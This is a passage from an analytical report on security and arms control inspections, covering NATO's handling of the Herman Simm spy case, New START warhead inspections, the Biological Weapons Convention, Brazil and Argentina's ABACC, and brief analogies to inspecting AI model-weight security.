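Estonia joined NATO in March 2004. Herman Simm, head of the security department at the Ministry of Defence, was its national security authority from June of that year until November 2006. He decided who could see which documents (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010, *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*). He was also responsible for protecting classified papers, for the secure data link with NATO and the EU, and for background checks on officials. He had been working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, since 1995.

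Estonian investigators counted the classified documents they could prove he had collected for the SVR. The Estonian Security Police give each figure as a minimum.

| Whose secrets | Restricted | Confidential | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Other states' and international organisations' | 82 | 247 | 33 |

That makes 386 documents, about 94 per cent of which contained other people's secrets. None was top secret, although he held a clearance for that level. He had also collected at least 2,908 internal documents on defence policy, the armed forces and communications. Other accounts give different totals. The Estonian prosecutor spoke of a few hundred classified documents, the Associated Press (2019) of more than 2,000 pages, and Schmid and Ulrich of thousands of NATO documents. Some of the difference probably comes from counting pages or including the internal documents.

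The extent of the damage is also in dispute. Schmid and Ulrich, in the German magazine *Spiegel*, described a classified 141-page NATO study that called Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. Among other things, he had betrayed information on how NATO bought, installed and used its cipher systems. Lobjakas reported that Raivo Aeg, the head of the Estonian Security Police, said on television that there had been "no irreversible catastrophe" and that no system would need rebuilding from scratch. But Aeg's own agency wrote in its annual review that much earlier work, including security systems, would have to be reassessed or rebuilt.

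The two press accounts contradict each other on whether Simm exposed any agents. Officials told Lobjakas that he had not. Schmid and Ulrich report that he passed on a disc, handed out at a 2006 NATO conference in the Netherlands, that named known and suspected spies and gave details of double agents. They quote his Russian handler as saying that the disc reached Vladimir Putin's desk. The handler is a poor witness, since he also told Simm that Moscow had made him a major general and later admitted that the rank did not exist.

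NATO's investigators were worried about the conferences Simm had attended, which included the annual security meetings at the alliance's military headquarters in Mons and two conferences on counter-espionage. A shared agency has to bring national security officials together to get them to apply the same rules, but those meetings also let a spy from one small country learn about the other members' security problems.

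### How he was caught, and what the inspections had found

*Simm had security clearance in 2007* (Withers, 2008) cites a senior government source who said officials had known for some time that there was a spy but not who it was. The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, and the German foreign intelligence service and the FBI joined the investigation. In September Simm's handler carelessly rang his mobile phone while the police were recording his calls. The police arrested Simm three days later, on 19 September.

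Schmid and Ulrich could not establish what first drew suspicion to Simm. The Security Police publicly thanked people who had reported approaches by his handler, Sergei Yakovlev, so Yakovlev's attempts to meet others in Estonia may have helped expose him. Everything known about Simm's detection points to counterintelligence work. The public record does not suggest that an inspection contributed, or that any inspection before the arrest had raised a concern about Simm or his department.

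Simm passed several checks. When the ministry hired him in 1995, the law gave the Security Police ten days for a clearance, and they found nothing to stop the appointment. He had been a trusted contact of the KGB, the Soviet security service, but the Security Police lacked the most useful evidence because the KGB's lists of officers and informants had not survived in Estonia.

The check most relevant to the shared agency came before Estonia joined NATO, when experts examined whether the country's system for protecting state secrets met NATO's requirements. They found that it did, according to the Estonian Security Police, who do not name the experts or say who employed them. Simm ran the ministry's department for protecting state secrets from February 2001 until May 2004, so the visiting experts would naturally have asked him or his staff to explain the system.

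Simm was cleared again in the first half of 2007. Jüri Pihl, the interior minister, said on the radio that NATO partners had also checked him exhaustively and that nobody had seen a hint of disloyalty. Pihl said any sign of trouble with Simm's personal finances would have led to closer scrutiny. But Lobjakas lists half a dozen properties, frequent holidays and a collection of expensive paintings, none of which had made the authorities ask questions. Simm had also lost his job as national police chief in 1995 over corruption allegations, which he denied.

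The experts who approved Estonia's system may have been right about everything they examined, because a registry can log every document correctly while the person in charge of it photographs the contents. In the same review that describes Simm's arrest, the Security Police reported no substantial breaches of the rules on state secrets in 2008. The police also promised to secure the "weak points of NATO security systems in Estonia" that the case had revealed. Either the experts had missed those weak points before 2004, or they had appeared later, or the rules did not cover them.

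The Security Police pointed out that larger and far more experienced allies had also employed traitors. Their two American examples, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both worked in counterintelligence. Security officials are attractive recruits for foreign intelligence services because their colleagues expect them to ask for sensitive files.

Under NATO's division of labour, the national authority supplies much of what the visiting inspector learns, including the records, the introductions and the explanation of how things work. If the authority's head is dishonest, the inspector relies mainly on the person with the most to hide. An inspector could reduce this reliance by choosing registries without notice, interviewing junior staff alone, and asking who approves the head's access and who reads the log of what he copies. Two-person approval for copying would probably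 have hampered Simm more than another background check, provided the second person didn't report to him.

An Estonian court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay 20 million kroons in damages, and two Russian diplomats lost their accreditation at NATO headquarters. There is no public sign that NATO penalised Estonia.

### Visits between two governments, and the EU's version

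Governments also check one another's security directly, rather than through NATO. Before two countries exchange military secrets, they usually sign an agreement on how each will protect the other's. Many American agreements allow security officials from either country, after consultation, to visit the other, discuss procedures and see them in use. The stated aim is to keep the two systems reasonably comparable, which is close to what the tripartite delegates wanted in 1951. American teams that survey a foreign government's security report to an interagency committee on the disclosure of military secrets, so a poor result can affect what secrets that government receives.

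The main advantage of the bilateral route is that the visitor owns the secrets and can stop sending them, whereas the Office of Security has to persuade a council on which the offender sits. But it requires many more visits. If each country in an alliance of 32 visited every other, a single round would take 992 visits, against 32 by a shared agency. In practice the large countries would do most of the visiting and the small ones would mostly host. Hosts would also have to satisfy visitors with different ideas of good security, a problem the British knew from 1952.

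The Council of the EU has a system closer to NATO's. Its security rules, in Decision 2013/488/EU, provide for assessment visits to member states, EU agencies, and outside countries and organisations that receive EU secrets. The Council can refuse to share secrets with an outside country or limit the exchange to less sensitive material, which gives it the same kind of leverage that NATO has over a candidate. It has much less leverage over a member. Checks by the two organisations may also not be independent of each other. Simm's department handled both EU and NATO secrets, so assessors from either organisation would have depended on him.

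A permanent office has advantages over a panel that meets when governments can agree on a date. It can return to Skopje and compare its findings with those from the last visit, while the tripartite group may never have heard the answers to its criticisms. The office also applies a single standard, and its inspectors don't have to worry that the host will inspect their own country in return, though the host still helps to fund and govern the office.

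Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether these advantages make NATO's secrets safer. The alliance does not publish its inspection reports on members, so the public cannot find out how many fail, how long they take to correct a fault, or whether any country has ever lost access to anything because of repeated failures. After Simm's arrest, intelligence officials from NATO headquarters reportedly went to Tallinn, but their findings stayed secret, and what the public knows about the alliance's damage study comes from the press. NATO has good reasons for this secrecy, since a list of members' uncorrected weaknesses would be very useful to the SVR. But secrecy also protects an inspectorate that misses things, and the one failure that the public can examine in any detail came to light through a criminal investigation.

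## Arms control declarations with and without inspection: New START and the Biological Weapons Convention

NATO's inspectors get much of their information from the host, and they have some reason to trust an ally. Arms control between rivals also starts with the host's own account, a declaration of what it holds and where. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side to send inspectors to check parts of the other's declaration against the actual weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons. Its members also file declarations, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, secretly violated it for years.

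### What each side declared under New START

The US and Russian presidents signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The US government explained the text to the Senate clause by clause in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

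The counting rule made inspection necessary. Under START, the treaty of 1991, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads, so a government that could count missiles by satellite could work out the total. Under New START the two sides counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile. This was more accurate, but two identical missiles could now carry different numbers, and a satellite can't see under a nose cone. (Each bomber simply counted as one warhead, because neither country keeps its bombers loaded from day to day.)

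Within 45 days of New START taking effect, the United States and Russia gave each other databases of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types, technical details and locations. Each government then had to report changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, their offices for exchanging treaty notices. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo stopped counting as deployed, and the government had five days to report it. Each government also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

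Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could read and look up in the database. This made it harder for a host to pass off one missile as another or to show the same one at two bases.

### A visit to a missile base

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight, Type Two, were for sites such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, and for confirming the other side's reports of what it had destroyed or converted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which defended the treaty, pointed out that the 18 inspections had to cover only 35 Russian sites, while the 28 inspections under START had covered 70 sites in four countries.

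A Type One inspection of a missile base followed a strict order:

1. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed point of entry, and within four hours its leader named the base.
2. Within another hour the hosts had to freeze the base. No missile, launcher or container large enough to hold one could leave, and nobody could begin work on the warheads.
3. The hosts had 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There an escort gave the leader a written statement of what the base held, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile.
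4. The leader then chose one missile for a warhead count. The leader could also choose one silo that the hosts had declared empty.
5. The hosts prepared the missile's front section, which carries the warheads. The inspectors kept the silo's edge in view during the work and checked that vehicles and rooms contained no other warheads.
6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section, from no more than five metres away, and count.

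The hosts had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. Emptying the base wouldn't have helped them either, because if fewer than half of its missiles were there, the team could go to another base, or go home without using up one of its ten visits.

Managed access protected the design of the warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead and other equipment, including the platform that held the warheads. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones, and no cover could obscure the number of warheads. Sometimes a front section also carried decoys or ballast, which did not count towards the limit. The hosts had to satisfy the inspectors that these objects were not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors chose where to measure, took two readings and compared the average with a threshold based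 on the background radiation. This revealed very little about the object beyond whether it was nuclear.

Other rules limited what inspectors could learn. Only the hosts could take photographs, and inspectors could speak to the base's staff only through the escort.

In a year of ten such visits, the Americans could count the warheads on at most ten of Russia's several hundred missiles. Edward Warner, who represented the defence secretary in the negotiations, told a Senate committee that this was enough to discourage cheating. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies between what it reported and "what is actually happening".

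### How the inspections stopped

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2020, ten years after the treaty was signed, the two had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The full quota for nine years is 324 inspections, so neither side can have left many unused. No inspections took place after that, so 328 is also the final total.

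Inspections did not resolve every dispute. The United States had converted some of its launchers so that they could no longer fire nuclear weapons, and Russia complained, even in a letter to the US Congress, that it could not verify that the conversions were permanent. The United States replied that the treaty did not require permanent conversion. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the two sides were still discussing this in the treaty's joint commission. More visits would not have helped much, because the two governments disagreed about what inspectors should look for.

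The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia told the United States it was closing its sites to inspectors. According to *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia said Western sanctions had made reciprocal visits impossible. It said its inspectors faced a ban on their aircraft, trouble with transit visas and difficulty paying for services, which gave the American side a "unilateral advantage". Russia then called off a joint commission meeting planned for November in Egypt. The Arms Control Association reported that Washington regarded Russia's obstruction of inspections as non-compliance and said it could not certify that Russia was keeping to the treaty.

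Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications. On 1 June the United States stopped sending most of its own and called the Russian suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Both countries said they would stay within the numerical limits.

By then outsiders had trouble judging whether Russia was doing so. The Washington Times (2023) listed Russia with 1,458 deployed warheads, 92 below the limit, but cited a State Department report that the real number might exceed the limit. Kelemen (2023), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, said there were no signs that Russia was exceeding the limits. She also quoted Steven Pifer of Stanford University, who warned that after two and a half years without inspections people would begin to doubt "the ability to deter cheating". These reports don't flatly contradict each other,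 but they show how wide the uncertainty becomes when inspectors can't choose a missile and examine it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its limits, but Donald Trump called it a badly negotiated deal and said, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). American officials wanted a new treaty that would include China, and Russian officials answered that Britain and France would then have to join too, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. Six months later a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according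 to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but such a statement gives inspectors no access.

New START inspections stopped because of a pandemic, sanctions and a war, not because of anything inspectors found. Each visit required the host government to issue visas to its rival's inspectors and admit them to its sites, so either country could end the system over an unrelated dispute.

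### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Since the late 1980s its members have also promised to exchange information every year, including on high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The promise is political, not legal, and a government that files a false form, or none, faces no set penalty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Borrie, 2022) dates the convention's small support unit to 2007. The unit handles the forms but does not carry out inspections.

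The forms also leave gaps. The one on past programmes covers only research and development since 1946. David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in inspections of the Soviet programme, thought this was far too little information to judge how big a programme had been or whether it had really ended (*Verification Yearbook 2002*).

Even a government that supports the convention may leave things out of its declarations. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been doing secret biodefence work which critics thought came close to breaking the treaty. Diplomatic sources said that the United States had not mentioned this work in its annual declarations, according to Jenni Rissanen's chapter in the same yearbook. If they were right, other members learned of the omission from a newspaper. The evidence is second-hand, since the sources were anonymous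 and the declarations were not public.

The Soviet case was much worse. In 1973, a year after it signed the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that served as cover for the research, development and production of biological weapons. An accidental release of anthrax from a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. By the mid-1980s the Americans and British had a good deal of intelligence about a weapons programme, but their leaders did not act on it. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat research institute, defected to Britain. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher took his information straight to Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let an American and British team visit.

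### The visits to Soviet, American and British laboratories

An investigation of one country turned into an exchange. By the time officials met in late 1990 to settle the details, the Soviet side expected return visits.

| Date | Visitors | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviets, with British observers | Dugway, Fort Detrick and the Pine Bluff site at Jefferson, and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
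| October 1993 | Americans and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Americans and British | Omutninsk, and Obolensk again |
| February 1994 | Russians | Two Pfizer sites, in Indiana and Connecticut, and the animal disease laboratory on Plum Island |
| March 1994 | Russians | Evans Medical in Liverpool |

The main public account, Kelly's, comes from one side. The teams sent their reports only to Washington and London, and the reports were still classified when he wrote.

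The Americans and British chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well. But negotiations over access, team size, vaccinations and the definition of each site gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles that could spread disease). At Koltsovo technical staff admitted researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, at Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

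The Soviet visitors to the United States saw the remains of a weapons programme that had ended in 1969, including derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick. They concluded that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly regarded this as an obvious attempt to match the accusation against their own government.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia formalized the process in the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had stopped its offensive research and agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time on 24 hours' notice, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. In May 1993 negotiators added rules on recordings, samples and managed access, which Kelly thought significantly limited what the visitors could investigate.

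A Russian commission of inquiry into the Leningrad institute had already shown that an inquiry could achieve little if the host country did not want to find out the truth. When the commission met in November 1992, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian members watched. The commission then announced that the institute was doing nothing improper.

The teams found more on the visits of 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they saw evidence of activity since 1975 that was hard to explain as civilian work, including large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. At Berdsk and Omutninsk they had difficulty agreeing with Russia on what counted as a site. Other organisations of concern shared the location, but Russia treated them as legally separate and would open them only if the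 visitors gave up another site on their list.

The return visits alarmed American industry. Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would let the Russians in. At one of the two sites, the Russians saw wartime anthrax-production equipment that had been derelict for decades. Russia also suspected Evans Medical in Liverpool of making anthrax, although the company had only packaged a vaccine against it. Government advisers helped Evans prepare, and Kelly says it handled the Russian requests without difficulty. He thought the visits were uncomfortable for the companies but unlikely to have harmed their business.

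No more visits followed. When the three governments met in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but Russia did not. It offered one in Moscow that October, which fell well short of what the other two had expected. Russia would not open its military laboratories, where the visitors believed the core of the programme was. The governments also failed to agree on access to relevant sites in other countries. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply. By then Western leaders were occupied with other business with Moscow that had better prospects of success.

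The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, and Kelly believed that they encouraged President Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. A second defector, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had been on the Soviet side during the first visits, later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the teams. But the teams never found decisive proof and could not establish whether Russia had stopped violating the convention. They also owed much of their success to defectors who had told them where to look and which explanations to doubt.

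Kelly was ambivalent about reciprocity. It helped Soviet officials persuade their laboratory directors to accept foreigners, and it kept the process going, but it also allowed Moscow to answer questions with counter-accusations. The three governments on the 1952 security panel had accepted from the start that they would all face review, whereas the Americans and British went to Obolensk to investigate suspected Soviet violations.

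### The American rejection of an inspection protocol

From 1995, more than 50 states negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, regular visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations to the convention. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of 218 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) gives the reasons at length.

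Mahley began with the number of facilities that could make biological weapons. Chemical weapons require certain precursor chemicals that companies produce in a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can visit every one. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of potentially relevant facilities in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands. Members would therefore declare a nearly arbitrary selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. He called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would take place in countries unlikely to build such weapons, because most of the world's biological industry is there.

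Mahley then argued that visits would harm innocent companies. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a market and the likely profit, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be why one firm produces more cheaply than another. To protect these secrets, a company would have to hide so much that it would look guilty, and competitors or hostile governments could exploit the suspicion. Even after hiding this much, the company could not be sure what inspectors had inferred.

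Biodefence raised a similar problem. The United States had the largest declared programme of any participant, and a full description would show an enemy which attacks the country could not stop. If the protocol let governments leave out sensitive work, a cheating government could use the same exemption. Mahley said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give reliable answers.

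Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake and said that several of the American objections had no basis in the text. They wanted states to judge the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls, protective equipment and the threat of a firm international response. On this view, visits only had to give a government considering a weapons programme one more reason to worry, even if they missed some cheating. They also doubted Mahley's claim that the United States had consistently voiced its objections. It had submitted some 16 of the more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and they found no sign in the American papers of steady dissatisfaction with the approach. That weakens the American account of the negotiations, but it has little bearing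 on whether a visit would expose a company's secrets.

Some Americans also favoured the protocol. Leonard, a former ambassador, told Congress that month that it was clearly imperfect but would improve American security, according to a summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

The 1994 visits are the closest thing to a test of the argument about secrets, and they provide evidence for both sides. Evans Medical and Pfizer both let in Russian officials, and Kelly thought commercial damage was unlikely. But he was a government inspector with no shareholders to answer to, and Pfizer plainly saw the risk differently. Kelly lists the industry's reaction among the causes of the American rejection seven years later. His experience in Russia also supports Mahley's point about suspicion, because visitors who were refused access there tended to assume the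 worst about what they had not been allowed to see.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether visits would deter anyone. If a visit has almost no chance of exposing a weapons programme, as Mahley believed, then it does not justify even a small loss of secrets. The Soviet case gives him some support, since the teams that found evidence in Russia had defectors to guide them, and random visits to declared sites would not have had that help. But the case also shows that Biopreparat could not explain everything it had built, even though it had prepared for visitors.

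*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reported in August that the other governments had decided not to finish the protocol without the United States. Their last session broke up in the early hours of 18 August without an agreed report (Acronym Institute, 2001), and the convention still has no inspectorate. There were obstacles besides American opposition. Mahley complained of a demand that protocol members give up their separate export controls, which his government and its allies were very unlikely to accept. But few states had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the text, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

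### Why the order of declaring and choosing matters

A declaration is worth more when the declarer does not know which part of it the inspectors will examine. Under New START, a Russian officer who handed over a list of warheads at a missile base knew that the Americans would check one line, but not which one. Any false number might have been the one they picked, so the safest course was to make every number true. The Soviet directors who received visitors in January 1991, however, knew well in advance which four institutes to prepare, and a government that fills in the forms under the Biological Weapons Convention can be confident that nobody will come to check them. Because the Russians could not predict the choice, inspecting a handful of missiles could provide evidence about hundreds of others. The arithmetic of such samples also applies to proposals for adapting nuclear verification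 to AI.

Inspectors who sample a declared list cannot find what the declarer left off it, which was part of Mahley's objection. New START partly avoided this problem because missiles are large, come out of known factories and travel between known bases, so a secret stock would have risked discovery by satellite. Satellites are less useful for finding a secret laboratory, which may look like any other building, or a secret copy of a model's weights, which can be kept on a disk in a drawer.

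Inspectors also need a question with a clear answer. Two people who look at a missile's front section for 15 minutes should agree on how many covered cones it has, but in biology they may agree on everything they see and still not know what it means. openDemocracy pointed out that legitimate biotechnology needs much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, and that the convention permits secret military research on defence. The visitors to Leningrad could see the milling machines but couldn't tell by looking whether they had ever ground salt.

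Inspectors could count a few aspects of model weight security. A company could declare how many copies of the weights it keeps, which servers hold them, who has access and how fast data can leave the building. Inspectors could then choose one server or one employee's permissions to check. But they could not count habits, such as whether a second approver really reads the requests. Freezing a missile base for a day keeps the warheads as they were when the inspectors landed, but if a company froze its systems, the inspectors would still be watching people who knew they were there. The New START rule that inspectors speak to staff only through an escort did not harm warhead counts. In a security inspection, it would rule out private conversations with junior staff, which the 1952 panel also lacked.

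## Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear inspectors

Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, still inspect each other's nuclear sites, whereas the Western and Russian teams that began visiting each other's biological sites in the same period stopped after three years. The two countries work through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which they founded in 1991 to verify that neither was using nuclear material for weapons. ABACC is a hybrid of a shared agency and a joint panel. It has a permanent headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, with its own equipment and records, but its inspectors are Argentine and Brazilian nationals who each inspect the other country's sites.

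### Eleven years of preparation

Brazil and Argentina started nuclear work in the 1950s and at first refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires the others to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Oliveira and Do Canto (2014) write in *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* that the two governments considered this discriminatory and harmful to countries without nuclear weapons, and so needed their own control system.

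Brazil and Argentina took a decade to build a joint nuclear inspectorate. In 1980 they signed a cooperation agreement under which they exchanged information about their nuclear programmes. In 1985 Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, both civilians who had taken over from military governments, met at Iguazú on the border. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working team of diplomats, scientists and technicians. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) credits democracy with bringing the two countries closer. It adds that American trade embargoes in the 1980s had led Brazilian companies to favour international inspections.

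Scientists also supported inspections. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes a symposium at which both countries' physics societies rejected work on nuclear weapons and proposed inspections and parliamentary oversight, with their own members as technical advisers. The proposal led to mutual visits to two of the most sensitive sites, Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and Brazil's installation at Iperó, part of a military-run programme.

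In November 1990 a further declaration at Iguaçu created a common accounting system and began reciprocal inspections, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. The treaty that established ABACC followed in July 1991, and each country promised in it not to test, use, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device. Officials and scientists had been visiting and corresponding for years by then, so the first inspectors already knew something about the other country's programme.

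### A permanent office with part-time inspectors

A Commission of four, two from each country, governs ABACC. A Secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians works under the Commission, planning the inspections and evaluating the results. The two most senior officers, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swap roles every year.

The inspectors work for ABACC part time. Each government nominates people from its own nuclear industry, the Commission appoints them, and the Secretariat calls them up for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors. The Secretariat used 55 of them in 2024, and those 55 spent 543 inspector-days on inspections, or about ten days each. Three full-time inspectors could cover roughly the same number of days, but they would be unlikely to know reactors, enrichment plants and fuel factories as well as people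 who work in them.

Like NATO's Office of Security, the Secretariat keeps the files between visits, so it can have the next team ask about an unexplained discrepancy.

### What the inspectors do

An inspection is mostly bookkeeping backed by physical measurement. The process starts well before anyone visits and continues after the team has gone home:

1. The operator describes the plant's layout, its capacity and the path that nuclear material takes through it. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the description.
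2. The operator records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or changes form. The national authority uses these records to prepare reports for ABACC, which processed 579 of them in 2024.
3. The Secretariat sends inspectors from the other country. They compare the operator's books with the reports, and ABACC's accounting staff follow up discrepancies, a procedure that Nicolás (1997), in *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures*, traces to the agency's first inspections in 1992.
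4. The inspectors count fuel rods, drums or gas cylinders and measure some of them with portable instruments. In 2024 they took 1,581 such measurements and sent 49 samples to laboratories, which determined how much uranium they contained and how enriched it was.
5. They also collect dust. A few particles can show that somebody has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.
6. Seals and cameras watch the material until the next visit. ABACC used 1,265 seals and 47 of its own cameras in 2024.

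| Activity in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks of a site's stock | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to verify a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

The first three rows add up to 112 inspections. Argentina has twice as many sites as Brazil (50 against 25), but many are small laboratories and stores. Brazil took up more of the inspectors' time partly because its Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections.

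The Secretariat concluded in 2024 that it had no evidence of non-compliance by either country.

### The four-party agreement

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. It makes the IAEA responsible for applying its own safeguards in both countries, alongside ABACC's. When the two countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they did not need a new inspection system, because the IAEA confirmed in 1999 that the four-party agreement met the treaty's requirements.

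The two agencies often inspect together to avoid duplicating work, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the visits. The agencies share cameras, seals and measuring equipment, and their auditors use the same software, which ABACC wrote. New inspectors practise on it with simulated audits. A liaison committee reviews the arrangement every year. Both agencies, the two national regulators and the two foreign ministries attended its 24th meeting, in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

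### The screens at Resende

The hardest test of the arrangement came in 2004 at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil mined uranium but had to send it to Canada and Europe for processing before making it into reactor fuel. It was building a plant at Resende to enrich the uranium itself.

An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The same machines can produce fuel for most power stations, which contains up to 5 per cent uranium-235, and material for a bomb, which usually contains about 90 per cent.

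In the spring of 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the enrichment plant and its equipment covered. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, Brazilian officials replied that they did not have to disclose every detail of the process. Brazil said that its centrifuge used two magnetic bearings where others had one, and that competitors would benefit from seeing the design. A press report reposted as Latin American Studies' *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* says the government proposed that the IAEA instead test the plant's surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges. One senior diplomat said that Brazil felt "deeply bothered, almost offended" by the suspicion.

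To see how far Brazil's offer would have gone, it helps to look at the sum that inspectors do at such a plant:

*unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)*

In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 100, ships out 98 and has 11.8 at the end, so its books are 200 kilograms short. Some of the missing uranium will have stuck to the insides of pipes and machines, and some of the gap will be measurement error. If it were all natural uranium, it would contain about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, so this gap would not be alarming in itself. A larger plant or poorer measurements would widen it. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a critical article on the dispute, Milhollin and Palmer (2004) wrote that the unexplained amount had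 been fairly small at Brazil's pilot plant, which had few centrifuges, but they thought it could be considerable at the new plant at Resende.

Inspectors can do this calculation without seeing the centrifuges, but it covers only declared uranium. An operator could bring in secret uranium, enrich it overnight and remove it, and the declared amounts would still balance. The operator could also reconnect the machines to pass the gas through more stages and enrich it further. Both schemes need pipes and valves to move the gas, so inspectors who can trace the pipework and compare it with the plant's approved design have a good chance of noticing an extra connection.

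On 18 October Brazil announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves while panels hid the other centrifuge parts, and the two sides eventually settled on this arrangement. Three IAEA inspectors spent 19 October at the plant. They compared it with the blueprints Brazil had supplied and tested whether they could do their work under the restrictions, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They returned on 16 November to check what Brazil had told them about the steps remaining before start-up. By the end of the month the IAEA and Brazil had agreed, and the plant could begin with small amounts of uranium for six to eight months, as MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported.

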